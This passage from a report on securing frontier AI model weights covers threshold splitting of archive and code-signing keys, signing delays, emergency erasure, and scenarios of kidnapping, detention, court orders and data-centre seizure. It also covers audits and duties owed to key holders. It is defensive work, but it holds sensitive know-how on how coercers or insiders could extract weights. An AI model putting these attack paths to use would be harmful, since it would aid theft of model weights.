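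Researchers have a serious objection to these limits, because someone studying how a model works internally may want to run dozens of small experiments in an afternoon, each with slightly different code. RAND acknowledges that many existing methods, including popular tools for debugging and for this kind of research, give the user full access to the weights and would break its rules. The draft SL5 standard would require each program that directly accesses the weights to be tested and signed. It lets researchers experiment more freely outside the enclaves with less capable models, but those models may not show the behavior the researchers want to study.

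The risk from coercion depends less on how many people have access than on how much a few of them can take. RAND gives an example in which each approved researcher may extract one gigabyte a month. An intelligence service that controls three of them for a year gets 36 gigabytes. If a tenth of a one-terabyte model is enough, that is about a third of the 100 gigabytes it needs. All 50 researchers in the example could extract 100 gigabytes in two months. A company can therefore give many people limited access if it also limits their combined output and notices when several of them use their full quota. It should be much stricter about permission to copy the model, because one copy contains all the weights.

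Protecting more people also costs more. For example, if full-time protection cost $500,000 a year per person, guarding 20 people would cost $10 million a year and guarding 170 would cost $85 million. Reducing the number of people worth threatening saves money and spares the others from living with guards.

The other security measures together cost more. RAND's Level 4 requires a security team of about 100 people and four independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. Level 5 requires eight such layers. The geographical limits may be an even greater burden, since Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company that accepts these restrictions when its competitors don't could fall behind.

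That is the main argument for government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach the highest level. Anthropic seems to agree that it can't get there alone. An unofficial summary of its 2026 announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the higher safety levels may be impossible for one company to reach. It quotes RAND's view that strong protection from state-level attackers is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. For a company that fears coercion, the risk is that such help gives one government more knowledge of its staff and systems and more influence over them.

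There is also little time to reach Level 5. Thiergart (2025), in the May talk *Security*, set a goal of making it possible for American laboratories within three years, and the draft standard's target is now 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the standard, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that on the present course AI will be automating AI research before any laboratory reaches Level 5.

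Much of the delay comes from chips and buildings, which take years to design, but splitting a code-signing key requires neither. Within a few months and with its existing hardware, a developer could require four signatures instead of two, remove the help desk's power to reset key holders' credentials, and give key holders a confidential number to call.

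## Assembling and testing a design for a frontier developer

A developer that combines these measures has to make sure that one doesn't undo another. The design below is illustrative, and a real company would need its own numbers. The developer is the one from the specimen threat specification, with three data centres and 16 people in charge of its keys. Nine are archive holders and seven are signers, and nobody belongs to both groups.

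| Key | What it protects | Who can use it | Who can erase it in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive key | The encrypted backup of the model | Any five of nine holders, three in each of three countries | Nobody |
| Production keys, a separate set for each data centre | The copies that serve customers | HSMs, which release a data key only to attested accelerators | Any two of the seven signers |
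| Code-signing key | The choice of programs that may run on those accelerators | Any four of the seven signers, with a 72-hour delay | Nobody |

### Why these numbers

The specification assumes that a foreign intelligence service can reach three holders, so a threshold of four would be just enough to protect the archive. A threshold of five allows for one mistake, such as a former holder whose old share still works. With nine holders, the company can lose four and still recover the model.

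With three holders in each country, no single government can compel enough of them to meet the threshold. Two governments could compel six, so the company should choose countries that don't readily enforce each other's orders. The specification put most of the holders in the United States and some in Britain, so the company has to recruit elsewhere. No more than four of the nine should be employees, because employees all answer to the same chief executive.

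People can't approve every server restart, so machines control the production keys. Each data centre has three HSMs that share a wrapping key, and any two together can use it. The HSMs send the data key only to an accelerator that has a valid attestation and is cabled directly to them, so someone who forges an attestation also has to get inside the building to get the key.

Signing code takes four of the seven signers because at most three live in any one country, so the service can coerce only three. Signers have to understand the code, so four are employees and three work for outside security firms. A chief executive could therefore order enough employees to sign, but each release is delayed for 72 hours, during which any two signers, including two outsiders, could cancel it. If coerced signers approve a program at six on a Friday evening, it cannot run until six on Monday evening, which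 gives their colleagues a working day to notice. The same rules apply to changes to the list of approved accelerators and to the HSMs' settings.

### Why erasing takes fewer people than disclosing

The company can recover from erasing its production keys because it still has the archive, but it can't recover from disclosing the model. Erasure should therefore be easier than disclosure, but only for keys whose loss the company can repair. The archive may be the last copy of the model, so the design has no emergency procedure for erasing the archive's key.

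The erasure threshold also can't be higher than *n* − *t*. If a coercer controls the *t* signers he needs, the *n* − *t* who remain free must be able to stop him. In a 4-of-7 split, the limit is three.

To choose between one, two and three, suppose each signer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being coerced over some period, and that the company has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each free signer in time.

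| People needed to erase | Chance that a coercer controls enough to halt production | Chance that the free signers can act when four are coerced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 97% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 73% |

Requiring two people to halt production is a reasonable compromise, but on these assumptions a coercer is about 230 times as likely to control the two people needed to halt production as the four needed to sign code. If production earns $20 million a day and takes three days to restore, a halt costs $60 million, and the expected cost is about $2.7 million per period. This is worthwhile if a leak would cost $5 billion and the ability to erase lowers its probability by more than about 0.05 percentage points. The expected cost is probably an overestimate, since most coercers would rather obtain the model than halt production.

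The company can limit the damage by letting two people erase the keys of only one data centre per hour, unless an intrusion alarm has gone off at the others. The other five signers then have two hours to save the third data centre by cancelling the credentials of the two people, which requires four signers. They also have to cancel those credentials before restoring production, or the coercer can halt it again.

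### What the delay costs

Distrust's *Threat Model* assumes that even a capable individual can exploit any vulnerability within 24 hours after it becomes public. Even if the signers approve a fix as soon as the flaw becomes public, the 72-hour delay leaves the company exposed for 48 hours. Five such flaws a year would mean ten days of exposure. Taking the affected service offline for those 48 hours would cost $40 million each time.

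Urgent flaws will probably be mostly in internet-facing software, so the design applies the delay only to machines that handle weights or keys. A smaller team can fix the other machines immediately. If a machine that handles weights or keys has an urgent flaw, six of the seven signers can approve a fix that takes effect after 12 hours.

This faster procedure doesn't make the coercer's task easier. Under the normal procedure, he needs four signers to approve his program and must also stop any two of the other three from cancelling it, so he has to control or isolate six people. But the company can't use the faster procedure if two signers are ill or on a plane. An attacker may also invent an emergency to hurry honest signers, so they should confirm the flaw with its discoverer or the software's maker.

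### Six events

#### Kidnappers take one archive holder

Suppose kidnappers seize a holder at home on a Friday night. They get his card, but his share is in a vault that requires a second person. Even if they took him there and got the share, they would have only one of the five they need.

He misses his check-in the next day and the company calls the police. The other eight holders then refresh their shares without him. The company loses no data, but it has to replace him until he is well enough to return, if he wants to. The kidnappers may demand money instead, so the company should name a negotiator who isn't a holder. The design kept the model secret but failed to deter the kidnappers, who either didn't know or didn't believe that one holder could not comply.

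#### A security service detains five archive holders

Suppose five holders ignore the travel rules and attend the same conference, where a security service detains them. The service still has to get their shares from vaults in at least two countries. With those shares it can decrypt the archive, so if it already has a copy of the encrypted backup, it gets the model and the company cannot reverse this.

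If the service doesn't have the backup, the company must replace it before the service reaches the vaults and finds a copy. The four remaining holders can't use the old key, but the data centres still have the model. The company encrypts a new backup from a data centre's copy, splits the new key among new holders and destroys every copy of the old backup. Until the new backup is ready, the company can read only the production copies, so it must immediately warn the signers not to erase the keys at the last working data centre. Otherwise, they could destroy the model while trying to protect it.

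Two assumptions failed. The coercer reached more holders than the specification allowed for, and the holders did not follow the travel rules.

#### A court orders the company to produce the model

The three archive holders in the home country can't comply by themselves, so they pass the order to the company's lawyers. If the board contests it and loses, the company asks at least two holders abroad to help. Their contracts should require them to help once a lawyer in their own country confirms that this is legal. If it isn't, the company can use a production copy instead, which requires four signers.

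The company must give the court what its final order specifies. It should offer experts supervised access to the model before it offers a readable copy, and a readable copy before any key. It should also tell the court about the emergency erasure procedure and show that the archive preserves the evidence, because using the procedure might otherwise look like obstruction. After a supervised inspection, the company can re-encrypt the model with a new data key.

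No assumption failed, since the specification allows for final orders from the home courts. A secret order would be harder to obey because key holders abroad should refuse any request that nobody will explain. The company should tell the court about this difficulty at the outset.

#### Soldiers seize a data centre

The erasure order erases the HSMs' keys, wipes the accelerators' memory and cuts the accelerators' power. Erasing the keys alone would leave readable weights in that memory. Staff in the building can neither give nor reverse the order, and the company tells them to obey the soldiers.

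The soldiers may cut the network cables first, so the data centre erases its own keys and shuts down after losing contact with both other sites for five minutes. Thiergart and colleagues set the same limit for responding to an alarm where secret material is outside a locked container. An ordinary network failure could also trigger the shutdown, so the cables should follow separate routes.

If all this works, the soldiers get hardware and encrypted disks, but they also get the model if they can read the accelerators' memory within those five minutes. The company loses the building's capacity, continues from the other two sites, and configures its systems to reject the captured accelerators. The assumption that guards and walls could keep attackers out has failed.

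#### A coercer forces four signers to approve a copying program

The coercer gets a valid signature on a program that copies the weights, but the accelerators won't run it for 72 hours. The request appears in a log that all seven signers receive. The three free signers compare the program with its published purpose, see that it reads far more data than it should, and cancel it. The company then checks on the four who signed and replaces the signing key's shares, losing a few days of software updates.

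If the free signers don't notice, the program starts copying on the fourth day. Limiting outgoing data to one megabit per second would give the company about nine more days before a tenth of a one-terabyte model had left. The limit wouldn't slow the theft of the data key, so accelerators should keep that key in a component that programs can't read.

The coercer reached four signers, one more than the specification allowed for. The design then depends on someone reading the log, which is easy to neglect after years of routine releases.

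#### A tamper alarm goes off by mistake

One HSM erases its keys because of a faulty sensor. The other two keep the data centre running, so the company loses only a device. If each of the nine HSMs has a false alarm once in 50 years on average, the company will have one about every five and a half years.

Staff inspect the dead HSM, the signers approve a replacement, and the two working HSMs issue it a new share. This takes at least 72 hours, and another failure in that time would stop the data centre. A coercer gets nothing unless he set off the alarm so that he could supply the replacement. The company should therefore buy spares in advance and keep them under guard.

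The assumption that the three HSMs fail independently is more doubtful. For its highest threat level, Distrust calls for destroying keys when the temperature, sound, air or light around the equipment changes significantly, but it has not yet specified how. If the HSMs followed this rule, a broken air conditioner could erase all three. The company would then have to restore the data centre from another site.

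### What published exercises have found

Kim Davies, who runs the IANA team, gave the most detailed account of a quorum losing a member at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021). Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of the DNSSEC root's seven recovery key shares, died in April 2021. He had kept the location of his share secret, as his role required, so neither his family nor ICANN knew where it was.

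ICANN had no emergency contact for him and found his relatives through their press interviews. After many months they traced the share to a bank in New York, although he had lived in San Francisco. The family flew to New York, had his deposit box drilled open and found the share in the sealed bag ICANN had given him in 2010.

ICANN never lost the ability to recover the key, but the case exposed weaknesses. The seven had confirmed every year that their credentials were safe, but nobody had tested the smart cards since 2010. Creating a new set of shares would have required all seven to meet, which the pandemic prevented. The backups were in the same buildings as the HSMs, so a disaster that destroyed all the HSMs would probably have destroyed the backups too.

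Davies told the workshop that recovery took four of the seven shares. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five, and its record of changes mentions no increase since 2021. If the threshold was already five when Kaminsky died, his death left one spare share, not two.

Clean audits did not prevent these problems. ICANN's management asserted that the system's controls were effective in the year to November 2019, but this kind of audit can easily miss a control the operator never adopted. PTI now requires each of the seven to prove every year that they still have their share.

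At the same workshop, Stefan Ubbink described an exercise at SIDN, which runs the Netherlands' .nl domain. Staff asked what they would do if they lost all their keys, and discovered that they hadn't backed up every working key. Their system replaced those keys every 90 days, but staff had to back them up manually. Losing them could have made signed .nl sites unreachable through about 60 per cent of Dutch resolvers. SIDN now creates a year's keys at a time and backs them up together. Staff found this serious gap just by asking the question, without testing a quorum.

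After losing its election key, the International Association for Cryptologic Research said it would require two trustees instead of all three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

These cases are good evidence that untested shares and backups fail in ordinary ways, but weak evidence about coercion, because none of them tested how key holders behave under threat.

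### Testing the design

Every three months, an auditor checks that each archive holder still has their share by sending them a random phrase to sign with it. In the earlier example, holder 1's share is 16. With a nonce of 5 and a challenge of 3, the answer is 5 + 3 × 16 = 53, which is 2 modulo 17. The auditor, who knows *g*^16 but not 16, checks that *g*^2 equals *g*^5 × (*g*^16)^3. The holder should repeat the test with the spare card.

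Asking holders to decrypt a test message would be more dangerous, because a coerced auditor could send them the real encrypted data key instead and collect the five decryption shares he needs. The auditor must also keep *g*^16 private, like any other value used to check shares.

Once a year, the company rehearses recovery by splitting a dummy key among the same nine people and using it to encrypt a terabyte of random data. Five holders then restore the data from the backup site, using only the written instructions. They work from separate places so that the rehearsal doesn't bring five holders together. The next year's group should include the four who did not take part. Staff should also practise restoring a data centre after an erasure.

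An unannounced drill can test the response to a duress code. A holder who has agreed to take part enters the code during an ordinary login, on a date known only to the holder and an outside examiner. The examiner records how long the alarm takes to reach someone, whether the other holders withhold their approval, and whether anyone makes the mistake of telephoning the holder. The drill should not include a staged kidnapping, and the police should know about the drill in advance.

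A few successful drills don't show that a response is reliable. A response that fails 26 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing ten drills in a row.

To find forgotten copies of keys and readable weights, two teams search separately and compare their lists. Suppose one team finds six copies, the other finds five, and three copies are on both lists. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10, but the teams have found only eight different copies, so about two have probably not been found. This assumes that the teams search independently and that all copies are equally easy to find. Well-hidden copies make the estimate too low.

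An outside team should test this design every year by trying to copy a dummy model with one signer's credentials and an administrator's help. The draft SL5 standard requires tests of whether someone can get data out, but lets the company decide how often to run them. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

Outsiders should also check the thresholds. Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, suggested at the 2021 workshop that people outside daily operations should calculate them from the chances of collusion and absence. From a rough calculation for a simple quorum, he thought the numbers would have to be "enormously bigger" to give the protection people might expect. On the 5 per cent assumption, a coercer has about a one in 30,000 chance of controlling five of the nine archive holders. Getting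 that below one in a million would take an 8-of-15 split. Crocker noted that ICANN had records of absences, but he knew of no data for estimating collusion, and the developer will likewise lack data for estimating coercion.

### How an auditor could fail the design

An auditor needs criteria that the company can't argue away afterwards. At PTI, for example, if staff lose track of any card or backup device while distributing a new key, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. For the illustrative design, any of the following would be a failure (the time limits are examples).

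| Subject | The design fails if |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Anyone can use the archive key with fewer than five holders or sign code with fewer than four signers, including through an administrator or a reset procedure |
| Placement | One government can reach more than four archive holders or three signers, or more than four people in either group are employees |
| Shares | A holder has not proved possession within three months and the company has not started to replace the share |
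| Recovery | The last rehearsal is more than a year old, took more than five days or needed help from someone not named in the instructions |
| Delay | An accelerator runs a new program early, or after two signers have cancelled it |
| Erasure | A test device can still decrypt its dummy data five minutes after two signers order erasure |
| Duress | The alarm takes more than ten minutes to reach someone, or the screen looks different from a normal login |
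| Copies | The auditor finds a key or readable model that is not on the company's list |
| Holders | A holder says in a private interview that they did not consent freely or cannot leave the role |

The auditor should test the machines as well as read the policy, and should ask the people in charge to state the thresholds from memory. The company must correct any failure before the system protects a real model, and the auditor repeats the failed test.

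### What the company owes the holders

Under the draft SL5 standard, staff with the most sensitive access accept special protocols and restrictions that continue after they leave. The company should accept duties in return.

The most important step is to obtain real consent. Candidates must know that the company will not release the model to save a kidnapped key holder. They should be able to discuss this with their families and with a lawyer whom the company pays but doesn't choose, and to refuse without harming their careers. A company that is unwilling to explain this rule shouldn't appoint key holders.

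Protection starts with a security check of the holder's home and a confidential phone number that relatives can also call. The company pays for legal defence if a government detains a holder for not doing something he is unable to do. It should also tell holders to comply with violent demands, since the design doesn't depend on them resisting.

Holders should be able to report a lost card without fear of punishment. The trustee who lost the association's election key resigned. Whatever the reason for that resignation, holders who expect to lose their jobs over an honest mistake will be slower to report it.

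ICANN's experience suggests keeping emergency contacts and a record of where each share is. Crocker proposed encrypting the locations so that several people have to cooperate to read them. The developer should do the same with the contacts, because an attacker could use a list of holders' relatives to choose hostages. If a holder dies, refreshing without the missing share is better than depending on finding it.

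Rotating key holders shares the burden, and the NIST guidance in the draft standard recommends rotation for two-person duties to reduce collusion. But a coercer may not believe that a former holder has lost access. Over ten years, nine posts produce about 45 former holders with two-year terms and about 22 with four-year terms. Four-year terms are therefore probably the better choice, provided that anyone can leave sooner.

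A holder should be able to resign at any time without giving a reason. The company suspends his credentials the same day, and the other holders refresh their shares within a week. The company then gives him a signed statement that his old share no longer works and continues to protect him for as long as someone might plausibly target him. It should also publish the rule that former holders have no access, since a private statement is of little use once a coercer has reached him.
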